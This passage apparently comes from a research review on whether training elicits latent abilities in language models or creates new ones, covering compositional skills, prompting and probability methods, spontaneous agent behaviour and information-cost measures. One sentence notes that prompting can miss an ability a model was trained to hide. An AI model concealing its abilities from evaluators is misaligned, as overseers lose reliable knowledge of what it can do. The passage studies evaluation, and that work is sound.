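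Their argument is that the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.3, independently of the others. It then solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the model solves the problem with probability 0.7^5, or about 17%. Making success on each step about 2.3 times as likely therefore makes success on the whole problem about 70 times as likely.

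Wang, Li and colleagues collected the multi-step problems that a base model failed in all 128 attempts. After training on single steps, the models solved 22.6% of these problems at least one time in eight, and they succeeded on about 60% of their attempts at that 22.6%. Accuracy on whole problems also correlated with the product of the accuracies on the individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. The researchers say that reward training amplifies the ability to do single steps and creates the ability to solve the whole task.

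Whether the ability seems absent before training depends on how many attempts the model gets. A problem was treated as beyond the model if the model failed it 128 times in a row, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. A model with a success rate of 0.24%, for example, would have a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts and a 99% chance in 2,000. Some of the problems that seemed impossible may therefore have been ones the model could solve, but only very rarely.

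Errors compounding across steps do not explain the results of the string experiment. If they were the only obstacle, a model with 90% accuracy on single functions should have scored about 81% on pairs and 73% on combinations of three. It actually scored below 25% on pairs and near zero on three. Intermediate strings may be somewhat harder to process than the original ones, but that probably does not account for so large a gap. The model needed more than reliable single steps, and reward training on pairs supplied at least part of what was missing.

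Training in the algebra experiment also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some single steps that they had previously done well, because it maximised the average reward without preserving each skill. A test that includes training can therefore hide an existing ability as well as add a new one.

### Where the parts do not combine

In other experiments, models trained on separate skills often failed to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models rewarded on two separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each but almost always failed problems that needed both. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports better results on writing programs that simulate moving objects. After reward training on six single skills, such as handling gravity or a moving box, success on new combinations rose from near zero to 60–70%, though it stayed near zero on problems with a different kind of motion.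 Adding a second effect to a simulation may require less planning than linking two mathematical methods. The results in *OMEGA* also suggest that skills combine only if they are closely related and the model has learned both well.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared training on single operations with training on sequences of operations. The operations acted on data structures, the arrangements in which programs store information. One copy of each model received rewards for single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another for sequences. Training on sequences usually improved single operations as well, but training on single operations did little for sequences, particularly when the model had to switch between inserting and deleting. On a task that splits into branches and later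 merges their results, Qwen3-4B-Instruct was near perfect on the separate steps, but after single-step training its performance on the whole task soon fell to almost zero as problems grew longer.

A stronger challenge is that reward training may not create these combinations at all. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, used 119 basic operations on coloured grids. Before fine-tuning, their models solved no two-operation tasks, even with 64 attempts at each. The models still scored 0% after supervised training on single operations followed by reward training. Supervised training that included 250 suitable two-operation examples raised the score to 33.6%.

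The examples had to require both operations. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally gives the same result as rotating it by 180 degrees, so a model can learn such an example as one operation. The 8-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 0.6% after training on examples with a one-operation shortcut, and 18.3% after training on examples without one. Reward training after good supervised examples added only 2.1 points at 64 attempts and made no measurable difference at 256 or more. It also did not improve results on tasks with three or four operations.

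Ma and Anand conclude that reward training sharpens what supervised training has installed. Their results count against the claim that reward training creates combinations, but they support the broader view that training can create an ability. After fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, the models went from solving none of the tasks to solving a third of them. A tester who fine-tuned on such a set without first testing the original model could easily credit that model with the ability.

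Early successes probably explain the difference between this experiment and the string study. Llama already solved some pairs of functions, which gave reward training something to reinforce, whereas the grid models solved none. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports evidence for this explanation from another set of string tasks. Direct reward training on chains of four functions never reached 3% accuracy. A short period of supervised training on combinations raised accuracy to about 40%, and reward training then raised it to about 50%, with half as much training as the failed attempt.

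Even when a model has many early successes, reward training may only choose among methods the model has already learned. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic problems in an invented notation. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of operations. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. One copy of the model learned only to work forwards, one learned only to work backwards, and one learned both methods but chose between them at random. All three scored about 80% on short problems.

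The researchers then used rewards to train the copies on longer problems. The copy that knew both methods learned which suited each type of problem and reached at least 95%. The forward-only copy levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only copy at about 50%, and neither discovered the other method. As in Countdown, reward training taught the model when to use something it could already produce. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also saw the chosen methods become more reliable on problems longer than those in the supervised data, but no new method appeared.

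### Whether a new combination counts as latent

Someone who favours the elicitation view can accept most of these results and still reply that the model already knew the functions or facts and training only connected them, so the combined ability was latent all along. By that definition, a child who can multiply and subtract already has a latent ability to do long division. Yuan and colleagues reject this view and count a reasoning strategy as a new skill if it systematically combines existing abilities and lets the model solve problems it could not solve before. They point to research on human learning, in which people acquire many skills this way and psychologists count those skills as new.

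The generous definition is too broad. Any complex ability breaks down into simpler ones if the pieces are small enough, so a model with a few basic skills would have almost every ability latent in it. The definition would also not distinguish the branching task, where near-perfect performance on the steps led to almost no success on the whole task, from the invented biographies, where models that knew the parts improved noticeably after just 50 combined examples.

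Defining an ability by success on whole problems avoids this, but then whether training created the ability depends on the number of attempts allowed. Li and Liu make this dependence explicit with accessible support, the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within a finite budget. If a model solves a five-step problem 0.24% of the time, the solution will usually fall outside this set with 128 attempts and almost certainly fall inside it with 2,000. The same training run would therefore count as creating the ability if the budget were 128 attempts, but as eliciting it if the budget were 2,000.

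When a developer is deciding whether to release a model, the meaning of a negative result depends on whether the developer counts only success on a whole task or also counts the skills it requires. Suppose a dangerous task needs two skills, and the model has both but fails to combine them. If the developer counts only success on the whole task, it should report that the model lacks the ability, but that report could be out of date as soon as a user trains the model on a few dozen or a few hundred combined examples. If the developer counts the separate skills, the report will cover this danger, along with many combinations that no one could get the model to perform without much more work.

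This view also affects what developers would have to do to keep an ability out of a model. If training can combine skills a model already has into a new ability, removing examples of the whole task from the training data may work only as long as nobody trains the model further. To keep later training from producing the ability, developers would have to withhold at least one of the component skills, which may be useful in its own right, such as ordinary chemistry or programming.

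## The view that only behaviour without task training counts

On this view, a score is evidence of an ability only if the model reached it without training on the task, because training can create the ability that the tester wants to measure. If the tester leaves the model's parameters unchanged, a success cannot come from the tester's own update, and the result describes the model that people will actually use. A stricter version also rules out cues in the prompt, because using an ability well includes noticing when to use it. In the Countdown experiments, the base model could write the expressions it needed but rarely did so for the puzzles that required them. A tester who trains the model or tells it which expression to use removes the part of the task that the model fails.

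The same standard is common in research on animals. Lea and Osthaus (*In what sense are dogs special?*, 2018) explain that researchers usually want to know whether an animal solves a problem the first time it meets it, not whether it can learn the solution. Trainers can teach dogs many string-pulling and box-opening tasks, but most dogs do not solve them on the first trial, whereas children above a certain age do. Chimpanzees seem to tell "same" from "different" spontaneously, while pigeons need extensive training. Animals can also learn during the test itself. To rule this out, *Kea show three signatures of domain-general statistical inference*, a study of New Zealand parrots, separately analyses first trials, of which the birds got 72% right. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, 2025) want AI researchers to adopt methods from this field, because tests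 designed for people can make a machine look more or less capable than it is.

### Four methods, from most to least cued

A tester can give the model a question, a set of candidate answers, both or neither.

In a forced-choice test, the model gets both. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, showed models a short context and two sentences, A and B, and asked which was better. The score came from the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B" as its reply. Since a model may favour one letter whatever the content, Pasternak ran each item in both orders and counted it correct if

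log P(A | good sentence is A) + log P(B | good sentence is B) > log P(B | good sentence is A) + log P(A | good sentence is B).

A constant preference for one letter adds the same amount to both sides and cancels out. The test measures whether the model can compare the candidates and report the result. With two options, guessing scores 50%.

To compare string probabilities, a tester needs candidate answers but no question. The tester adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in each candidate, and the model passes if the correct one has the higher total. The candidates are often a minimal pair, such as "Mary is sad" and "Mary are sad", so that length and word frequency have little effect. Where lengths differ, *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compared the average log probability per token instead. The method measures which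 string the model is more likely to write, so a model passes if it gives the right continuation a probability of 0.002 and the wrong one 0.001, even though it would write the right one only about once in 500 attempts.

In prompted production, the model gets a question and writes its own answer, which a program or a person then checks. The model can rarely pass by guessing; it has to interpret the request correctly, find the answer and put it in a form the checker recognises.

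In a spontaneous-production test, the tester prompts the model with text that contains no question, no candidate answers and no mention of the behaviour of interest, then collects a large amount of output and counts how often the behaviour appears. People or other models usually label the output. The count depends on what the model tends to do as well as on what it can do.

Researchers do not use these names consistently. Hu and Frank, for example, use "forced choice" to mean comparing the probabilities of candidate answers that the prompt does not list, which is closer to the string-probability method.

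### Harder formats and smaller models

Psychologists use the term "task demands" for the parts of a test that are unrelated to the ability under study, such as understanding the question or holding back another response. Infants of six to nine months look towards objects when someone names them, well before they can say the words, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Task demands are different from difficulty, since larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, while putting the same sums into a story changes its demands.

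Hu and Frank investigated whether task demands lower the scores of weaker models more than those of stronger ones. They tested 13 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, all from early 2024 or before. In the first comparison, the models either wrote an answer, or the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to fixed candidate answers. The tasks were digit patterns and trick questions. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. In the second comparison, which tested language, the researchers either asked a model which word was likely to come next or which of two sentences was more grammatical, or they read the model's probabilities directly.

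The more demanding method generally gave lower scores, and the gap tended to be smaller for larger models. The Pythia family was the main exception. The researchers tested ten copies of OLMo 7B saved at different stages of training, and progress appeared earlier with the less demanding methods. The size or stage at which an ability seems to emerge therefore depends partly on the response format.

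The trick questions are the weakest part of this evidence. The probability test compared only two answers, so a model with no relevant ability would score about 50% on it but close to zero when writing its own answers, which alone would produce a large gap. The small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one but preferred other, stranger answers to both, so this is weak evidence that they could solve these problems. The language comparisons avoid this difficulty. Guessing scores 50% under both grammar methods, and the word-prediction comparison uses the probability of the same word each time. The gap was also smaller for larger models in these comparisons, although on grammar it stayed fairly flat for Pythia and OLMo, which performed near chance whenever the researchers asked them directly.

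Listing the options does not always make a test less demanding. Hu and Frank mention a study by West and colleagues in which models were better at writing answers than at choosing them, possibly because the wrong options were designed to mislead. The older models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested likewise fell behind on MMLU mainly when they had to choose from a list.

### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

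Pasternak compared prompts with string probabilities on how stress changes the meaning of an English sentence, which earlier comparisons had not covered. "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a fine answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. The test had 282 such pairs, each with eight ways of marking the stress, including capitals, bold and italics. The 17 models came from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families and had between 600 million and 35 billion parameters.

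String probabilities scored above chance for every model. For the smaller models they also scored higher than prompting, as Hu and Frank would predict, but for the larger Gemma 4 models forced-choice prompting scored much higher than string probabilities. The 31-billion-parameter model scored 95.3% with one wording of the question and 91.7% with another. Prompts that showed one sentence at a time and asked for a yes or no generally scored lower than forced choice.

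Pasternak suggests that models rarely emphasise words unless the conversation already contains emphasis. Without it, both sentences in a pair are unlikely as output, which makes the difference between their probabilities less reliable. Forced-choice tests avoid this problem because the sentences are already in the prompt. To check this explanation, Pasternak replaced the usual markers with random punctuation, which models should be even less likely to produce. Forced choice lost less accuracy than string probabilities, and the number of cases in which it was significantly ahead rose from five to twelve.

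The paper also considers whether prompting and string probabilities measure the same knowledge. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) had found no sign that models judge sentences using the knowledge they write with. One could conclude that these judgements rest on facts about language, and that only string probabilities measure real competence. Pasternak suggests instead that models may use different knowledge to interpret input and to produce output. Prompting would then test something like comprehension, string probabilities would test something like production, and neither would be the only true measure of competence.

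The experiments do not settle this. They show that an unusual style interferes more with string probabilities than with the other method, which could happen even if both methods drew on the same knowledge. Pasternak also notes that the earlier study rests on a failure to find an effect. Either way, two tests of the same unmodified model can give very different scores, so a tester who does not train the model still has to decide which score to believe.

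### The case for prompting

In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue that prompting is a behavioural science and that researchers wrongly dismiss it as a collection of tricks. They distinguish prompt engineering, a search for the wording that scores best, from prompt science, in which researchers vary prompts to test falsifiable claims. For example, researchers found by prompting that adding "let's think step by step" improves mathematics scores, and developers later trained models to reason step by step.

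Controlled changes to a prompt can also show how far an ability extends. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Holtzman and Tan describe work by McCoy and colleagues in which a model could decode such a cipher but had trouble encoding it. The model also did much better with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, than with others. A model that had learned the general method should not depend so much on the size of the shift. This pattern shows more about the ability than a single score would, and finding it did not require training the model.

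Critics object that small changes in wording can change the result, and that a tester can keep trying prompts until one gives the desired score. Holtzman and Tan reply that sensitivity to wording is useful evidence about what influences a model. They add that a language model alone only defines probabilities, so testers can only evaluate it together with a prompt and a method for choosing tokens. In their view, if a better prompt raises the score, that combination has the ability.

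This reply is more convincing for successes than for failures, because when one combination fails, another may still succeed, and nobody can try every prompt. It also leaves open how much of a success is due to the model. A prompt may contain a method that its writer worked out, and a few solved examples may teach the model the task without changing any parameters, much as an animal may learn during its first few trials. A zero-shot prompt avoids the second problem but may not make the task clear. Prompting can also fail when someone has deliberately trained a model to hide an ability. In any case, the paper makes a good argument for experiments without training but gives no reason to ignore evidence from experiments that use it.

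### Behaviour that nobody asked for

Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun (2024) argue in *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* that even a neutral question gives too much away in tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs to others. In the standard test for children, Sally hides a marble and leaves, Anne moves it, and the researcher asks where Sally will look for it. The question directs the child's attention to what Sally believes. Psychologists therefore developed tests that measure how long infants look at a scene instead of asking a question, but other researchers have had trouble replicating some of the results.

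Gurney and colleagues point out that AI researchers have relied almost entirely on prompted tests of theory of mind. One language model passed 75% of 40 such tests, but failed after another researcher made small changes to the stories. They propose also looking for spontaneous theory of mind, as when an assistant notices that a person is searching for something and offers to help, but they report no experiment. They add that choices about a system's design, training and reward can act as prompts, so a system may still be cued when no one asks it a question.

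Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, removed most of the cues in the prompt. They started 16 open models with phrases that suggest no topic, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down.", and left out the chat template, the fixed formatting that normally separates the user's messages from the model's. Each model produced 16,000 texts, which another language model sorted by subject. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Meta's Llama models wrote most often about literature, but only in 9.1% of their texts. A further model rated 68.2% of GPT-OSS's programming texts as advanced or expert in difficulty, compared with 27.6% of Llama's.

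These figures describe what the models tend to write about, but they do not show that the content is correct. A text about a difficult algorithm may contain a wrong solution. Law made up less than 0.2% of GPT-OSS's texts, but Kwon and Zou note that the GPT-OSS models do not necessarily do worse than the others on legal tests. They conclude that a model's preferred topics are not a reliable guide to its competence. The output also depends heavily on the format. With a normal chat template, models often gave a short reply asking what the user wanted.

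Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, observed models over longer periods. He ran six commercial models three times each as agents, with software that called them repeatedly and let them use tools. He gave them a memory store and a way to message a human operator, but no task. The agent built projects in seven of the 18 runs, experimented on its own behaviour in four, and wrote philosophy about its own nature in seven. GPT-5 and o3 always built projects, while Claude Opus 4.1 always wrote philosophy.

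In one run, o3 devised a variation on a search algorithm inspired by ant trails, derived equations for it, wrote a simulation and found four bugs by working through the code. This is good evidence that the model could plan and carry out connected work over ten cycles without instructions for each step. The agent could not run the code, so the run did not test whether the algorithm works.

The choice of activity is harder to interpret because the setting influenced it. The system prompt described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" that existed in cycles, which invites exploration and self-reflection. The operator's replies also influenced the choice. When one Claude agent applied Gödel's theorems to its own situation, the operator questioned the connection, and the agent moved on to scientific theories. The agreement between runs is less impressive because Szeider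 set the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, between 0 and 0.2 for the models whose setting he reports. Repeated runs should look similar at such low values, although Grok 4 showed all three patterns at a temperature of 0. Szeider thinks the behaviour most plausibly comes from training on human text rather than self-awareness.

### What silence can show

No agent run produced a request for more capabilities, but each model had only three runs. A model that produced such a request in half of its runs would still have a one-in-eight chance of producing none in three. Larger samples help, but a behaviour that appears once in 100,000 texts would still be missing from a set of 16,000 about 85% of the time. A model may also be able to play chess without chess ever appearing in its output, however much text the tester collects.

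Animal researchers have the same difficulty interpreting failures. *Inherently Analog Quantity Representations in Olive Baboons (Papio anubis)* describes an experiment in which untrained macaques could choose the larger of two small piles of apple slices but failed with larger numbers, such as 4 against 5. In a later joystick version of the task, macaques succeeded with large numbers. The mirror test, in which an animal has to use its reflection to find a mark on its face, raises a similar problem. Liu, Liu and Huang (2017), in *Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys*, point out that failing the test hardly shows that an animal lacks self-recognition, although passing can show that it has it.

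A control can make a failure more informative. Ahmad, Reiderman and colleagues (2025), in *Wild recognition*, ran 135 tests on 51 wild baboons, using a laser pointer to make the mark. The baboons touched marks on their hands and feet, which they could see directly, but showed no sign of recognising themselves in the mirror, so lack of interest in the marks does not explain the failure. A language-model tester could similarly give the model easy questions in the same format as the hard ones. If the model answers the easy questions but fails the hard ones, the format probably did not cause the failure.

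Ahmad and colleagues also describe a result that is awkward for the view that only untrained behaviour counts. Chang and colleagues had trained macaques to connect what they saw in a mirror with what they felt on their bodies. The animals later used mirrors to groom under their chins. Nobody had taught them to do this, but they might never have done it without the earlier training. The same problem arises when training a language model on one task improves its performance on another.

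Spontaneous output can also overstate a model's ability if the model is repeating its training text. One DeepSeek text in Kwon and Zou's collection was written as a saved chatbot conversation, with a mathematics question from a human and a solution attributed to GPT. The researchers could not tell whether the model had copied it from its training data or made it up. A copied solution would not show that DeepSeek could solve the problem. For model families with public training data, such as Pythia and OLMo, a tester can search for the original. For most others, the practical check is to give the model an altered version of the problem, but the test is then no longer spontaneous.

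A further problem is that few available models are untrained in the relevant sense. Szeider used commercial models that had already been through post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Leaving out the chat template does not undo that training. Of the Qwen texts that broke down into repetition, 27.8% contained stock assistant phrases such as "let me know". Even base models such as Qwen's may have seen instructions in pretraining. An ability or a report of an altered internal state that looks spontaneous may therefore be something a developer trained the model to produce. Testers who do not train the model rule out only their own contribution, and outsiders usually cannot check what training the developer did.

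How much excluding training matters for safety depends on who can fine-tune the model. If a developer offers a model only through its own service and does not allow fine-tuning, tests without training cover most of what users could get from it, provided the testers put as much effort into prompting as the users will. If the developer releases the parameters, anyone with suitable data and computing power can train the model further, so tests without training miss one of the main routes to a dangerous ability.

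## The view that having a capability is a matter of cost

A model that lacks an ability today might gain it after a few minutes of fine-tuning, or it might need a new dataset and a lot of compute. Asking only whether the model has the ability hides this difference. Some researchers therefore ask how much it would take to bring the model to a given score. They have proposed measuring the information the model absorbs in training, the length of the shortest program that gets it to the score, or the amount of sampling and search it needs to produce the behaviour.

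### Counting the bits a model absorbs

Donoway and colleagues base excess description length (EDL) on a link between prediction and compression. Labels are the correct answers in training data. If a model gives a label a probability of p, an efficient code built from the model's predictions can store that label in −log₂ p bits. A label with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, one with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.81 takes about 0.3 bits. This number of bits is also the loss that supervised fine-tuning is designed to reduce.

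Suppose Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have an identical copy. She could send him all its parameters, but she can send a shorter message containing only the encoded training labels. Both have the original model and the questions, and they have agreed on every detail of the training, but only Alice has the labels. She encodes the first label using the model's current predictions, and Bob decodes it with his own copy. Both then train on that label, so their models stay identical, and they use the updated model for the next label. Once Bob has every label, he can repeat any further passes Alice made through the data without receiving anything more.

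The length of Alice's message is the sum of the losses on first exposure, each measured just before the model trains on that label. Some of this cost would remain however well the model learned, for instance because a question has several equally good answers. EDL therefore subtracts what the trained model would need to encode the same number of new labels:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L.

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on label i on first exposure, n is the number of labels, and L is the trained model's average loss per label on fresh test examples.

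In an invented example, two models both start at a loss of 3 bits per label and finish at 0.3. One trains on six labels, which take 3, 1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 bits to encode, so the message is 5.3 bits long. The trained model would need 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 bits for six new labels, so its EDL is 5.3 − 1.8 = 3.5 bits. The other model trains on twenty labels. The first ten take 3 bits each and the next ten take 1.5 bits each, which makes a 45-bit message, and later passes bring the loss down to 0.3. Its EDL is 45 − (20 × 0.3) = 39 bits. The larger number of labels does not explain the difference, because fourteen more labels at 0.3 bits each would add nothing to the first model's EDL.

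EDL can be negative. If a model trains on the same examples for so long that it gets worse at new ones, its final loss may exceed its average loss when it first saw each example. Donoway and colleagues prove that expected EDL cannot fall below zero as long as no training step makes the model worse on average.

### What EDL counts in simple cases

Donoway and colleagues use several idealised cases to show what the measure counts. In one, the labels are random. If there are four equally likely labels, each takes 2 bits to encode when the model first sees it. The model may memorise all of them, but new labels still take 2 bits each, so EDL for n examples is 2n − 2n = 0. Training can use a lot of computation and change the parameters substantially without adding to EDL, because nothing the model learned applies to new examples.

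In another case, the model can already apply several rules and must learn which one is right. If there are eight equally likely rules and each gives a different answer to the first question, the correct answer has a probability of 1/8 and takes 3 bits to encode. It also identifies the right rule. If that rule determines every later answer, the final loss is zero and EDL is 3 bits, however complicated the rule is. A single example can therefore greatly improve a model that lacks only information about which task the tester intends.

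Donoway and colleagues go further and suggest that a yes-or-no label could single out one of many rules while adding only 1 bit to EDL. Their formal result does not support this. They assume that exactly one rule fits the label and that the rules are spread evenly over the possible labels, and both can be true only when there are as many labels as rules. If 1,024 rules split evenly on a yes-or-no question, the answer eliminates half of them. If only one of the 1,024 rules predicts "yes" and the answer is "yes", the answer does identify the rule, but it had a probability of 1/1,024 and so takes 10 bits to encode.

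Some abilities require a model to learn many separate things. Suppose a task involves K concepts, each example shows one of them at random, and a single example is enough to learn a concept. Let Δ be the number of bits the model saves on a label once it knows the concept. The expected EDL per example is then approximately

(KΔ/n) · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)].

With 100 concepts and a saving of 3 bits, this gives 0.14 bits per example for a training set of 10, about 0.9 for a set of 179, and 0.3 for a set of 1,000. Early on, the model needs extra bits for each new concept but improves little on a test made up mostly of other concepts. As it covers more concepts, what it has learned starts to help with new examples. After that, most examples repeat familiar concepts and add nothing. The value peaks at about 179 examples, when the model has seen about 83% of the concepts, well before the 519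 or so examples it would need on average to see them all.

Rare cases have little effect on EDL. If a rule applies to 1% of test questions and learning it lowers the loss by 1 bit on each, the average loss falls by only 0.01 bits per question. A model could therefore learn something dangerous about a narrow subject with hardly any change in EDL, unless the tester measures EDL on questions about that subject.

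EDL also includes information about the format of the answer. A model that has to write "The answer is 12" may learn the first three words from a handful of examples and the arithmetic much later. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the loss on the answer itself, or teaching the format beforehand.

### Signs of elicitation and acquisition

These cases suggest that when training elicits an existing ability, the first examples should supply most of the useful information, so EDL per example should fall from the start as the training set grows. When a model has to acquire an ability, EDL per example should rise for a while before it falls.

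For the first invented model, EDL per example falls as the model trains on more labels. It is 2 bits if the model trains on only one label and its loss drops from 3 bits to 1, and about 0.6 bits with all six labels. For the second model, EDL per example rises and then falls. It is zero if the model trains on only five labels and its loss stays at 3 bits, and almost 2 bits with all twenty. With another eighty labels at 0.3 bits each, it would fall to about 0.4 bits.

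Donoway and colleagues report both patterns in experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with Llama 3 models (1 to 8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 models (1.5 to 14 billion) and a model trained on simple stories. When they shuffled the labels, EDL dropped to nearly zero, as it should. *Bits That Count* also covers reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following, and finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance.

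The best evidence comes from varying what a model has learned before training on the target task. Donoway and colleagues first trained models on a skill in one form, such as multiplication written with operators. Training on the target task then showed the pattern of elicitation instead of acquisition, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is more convincing than a comparison of easy and hard tasks, because the task stayed the same and only the model's preparation changed. It shows that EDL depends on prior learning, but a low EDL can still come from training that supplied a missing link between already learned parts.

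A LoRA adapter can hold only a limited amount of information, and beyond some number of bits per trainable parameter it performs worse than full fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues put this threshold at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit for acquisition. For the rank-8 adapter with 65,536 parameters described earlier, that would be roughly 650 to 6,500 bits for elicitation and more than 65,000 for acquisition.

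The figure is a hundred times lower when the task is familiar, which may reflect how little the model had left to learn more than how much the adapter could store. It is hard to see why a parameter should hold less information because the task is familiar. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical explanation for the thresholds, but *Bits That Count* uses EDL to predict when LoRA will fall behind full fine-tuning, which is useful whatever the explanation.

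EDL per example may fall at first because the model is picking up the answer format from its first few examples, before it has learned any of the skill. A tester with only a small dataset would see this fall, miss the later rise and wrongly conclude that the ability was latent. Scoring only the answers reduces this risk if the tester can separate the answer from its wording.

### The shortest program that does the task

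Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the length of a computer program to measure how hard an ability is to obtain. They define a task T by its possible inputs, how often each occurs and how to score an output. The complexity of the task at a target score δ, written C(T), is the length in bits of the shortest self-contained program that scores at least δ on average. C(T | model) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the same score when it can also use the model's parameters, which do not count towards its length.

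The difference, C(T) − C(T | model), is the information the model contains about the task at that score. A program that prints a particular 20-digit safe combination needs only about 66 bits for the digits, so C(T | model) is small even for a model that has never seen the combination, but C(T) is just as small and the difference is close to zero. A short program is evidence of what pretraining supplied only if the task would need a long one without the model.

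No procedure can compute these lengths for every task, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues look for short programs that work. They write the programs in Python and treat its libraries as part of the machine, so library code doesn't count toward a program's length. A data program contains compressed training examples. It unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them and answers the test questions. A parameter program contains an adapter's trained parameter values and adds them to the model. A prompt program contains compressed text, such as a few solved examples, and places it before each question.

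Data programs are similar to Alice's message. The researchers compress each batch of examples using the model's own predictions before training on it, so the program is shorter when the model predicts the data better. But a data program must also contain the questions, which Bob already had, and nothing is subtracted from its length for what the trained model still cannot predict. In the invented example with twenty labels, the program would need 45 bits for the labels instead of 39, plus the questions and some code.

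Prompts worked best in very short programs, training examples in medium-length ones, and adapters in long ones. The 4,358-bit program that brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K was in the range where prompts tend to work well, so some of its gain may have come from showing the model how to answer. At least 2,080 of those bits, nearly half, must have been code for loading and running the model, because none of the scripts was shorter than that. A program of about 151 kilobytes, some 275 times as long, raised the score by only 6 more points, to 78.4%.

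On translation from English to French, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows rules such as "do not use commas", all the models needed longer programs, of slightly more than 10 million bits (about 1.25 megabytes), to reach their best scores. Even the network with random starting weights, which had solved almost no GSM8K problems, reached 26.6% on IFEval. A model can evidently follow some of the rules without having learned much about language, so part of an IFEval score is weak evidence of what pretraining contributed.

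### Post-training and program length

Post-training greatly shortened the programs needed for high scores. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and one of about 25 million bits on IFEval. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference on either test. Post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3's went from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

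Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making what the model had learned in pretraining accessible again. However, both models' post-training included training data for both tests. SmolLM3's, for example, included artificial questions derived from the GSM8K training set and exercises based on IFEval's rules. If a model learned something entirely new from that data, a short program would then be enough to elicit it, and the drop in program length would look the same.

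To separate this effect, the researchers made the same comparison on translation and on e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. This check is sensible but cannot settle what post-training did, because the two models trained on roughly 150 and 180 gigabytes of post-training text, which may well have contained useful practice for tasks not deliberately included.

Task complexity is specific to the version of the model that the tester examines. This is the relevant measure for a developer about to release that version, whether post-training revealed the ability or taught it. A researcher who wants to know what the model learned in pretraining has to measure the base model instead.

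### What a model can produce within a budget

Li and Liu base their distinction between elicitation and creation on accessible support, meaning the behaviours a model can already produce within a limited budget. They include the budget because a language model assigns some probability, however small, to almost every possible sequence of tokens. In a strict mathematical sense, it can therefore write nearly anything, including a correct solution to a problem far too hard for it.

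Their argument borrows a formula from physics, where a system's free energy combines its energy with its disorder. For a single prompt, let p(y) be the base model's probability of response y and q(y) its probability after training. Give desirable responses a low energy E(y). The ideal result of training then minimises

F(q) = Σ q(y)·E(y) + β · Σ q(y)·log[q(y)/p(y)].

The first sum is the average energy. The second measures how far the trained model has moved from the base model, and β sets the price of moving. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, F is lowest when E(y) + β·log[q(y)/p(y)] has the same value for every response. Rearranging gives

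q(y) = p(y)·e^(−E(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For reward training, the energy is the reward with its sign reversed, which gives the factor of e^(R/β) described earlier.

Supervised fine-tuning fits the same formula if the energy of a response is −β·log[d(y)/p(y)], where d(y) is its share of the demonstrations, although Li and Liu acknowledge that the training never calculates this energy. When the demonstrations contain a response to which the base model gives almost no probability, d(y)/p(y) becomes enormous. Describing the training as an adjustment of existing behaviour then no longer explains much, because the demonstrations are supplying the behaviour.

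For reward training, the formula also gives the condition for a rare response a to overtake a common response b:

log[q(a)/q(b)] = log[p(a)/p(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)]/β.

Suppose the base model gives a wrong answer half the time and the right one once in 1,000 attempts, and only the right answer earns a reward of 1. The right answer becomes the more common one when 1/β exceeds log 500, or about 6.2, so β must be below 0.16. If the right answer appears only once in a billion attempts, β must be below 0.05. Both are fairly ordinary settings, so either change is possible under the formula. In practice, the number of samples is a much tighter limit, because training can reward a correct answer only after sampling one, which would take about 1,000 attempts on average in the first case and a billion in the second.

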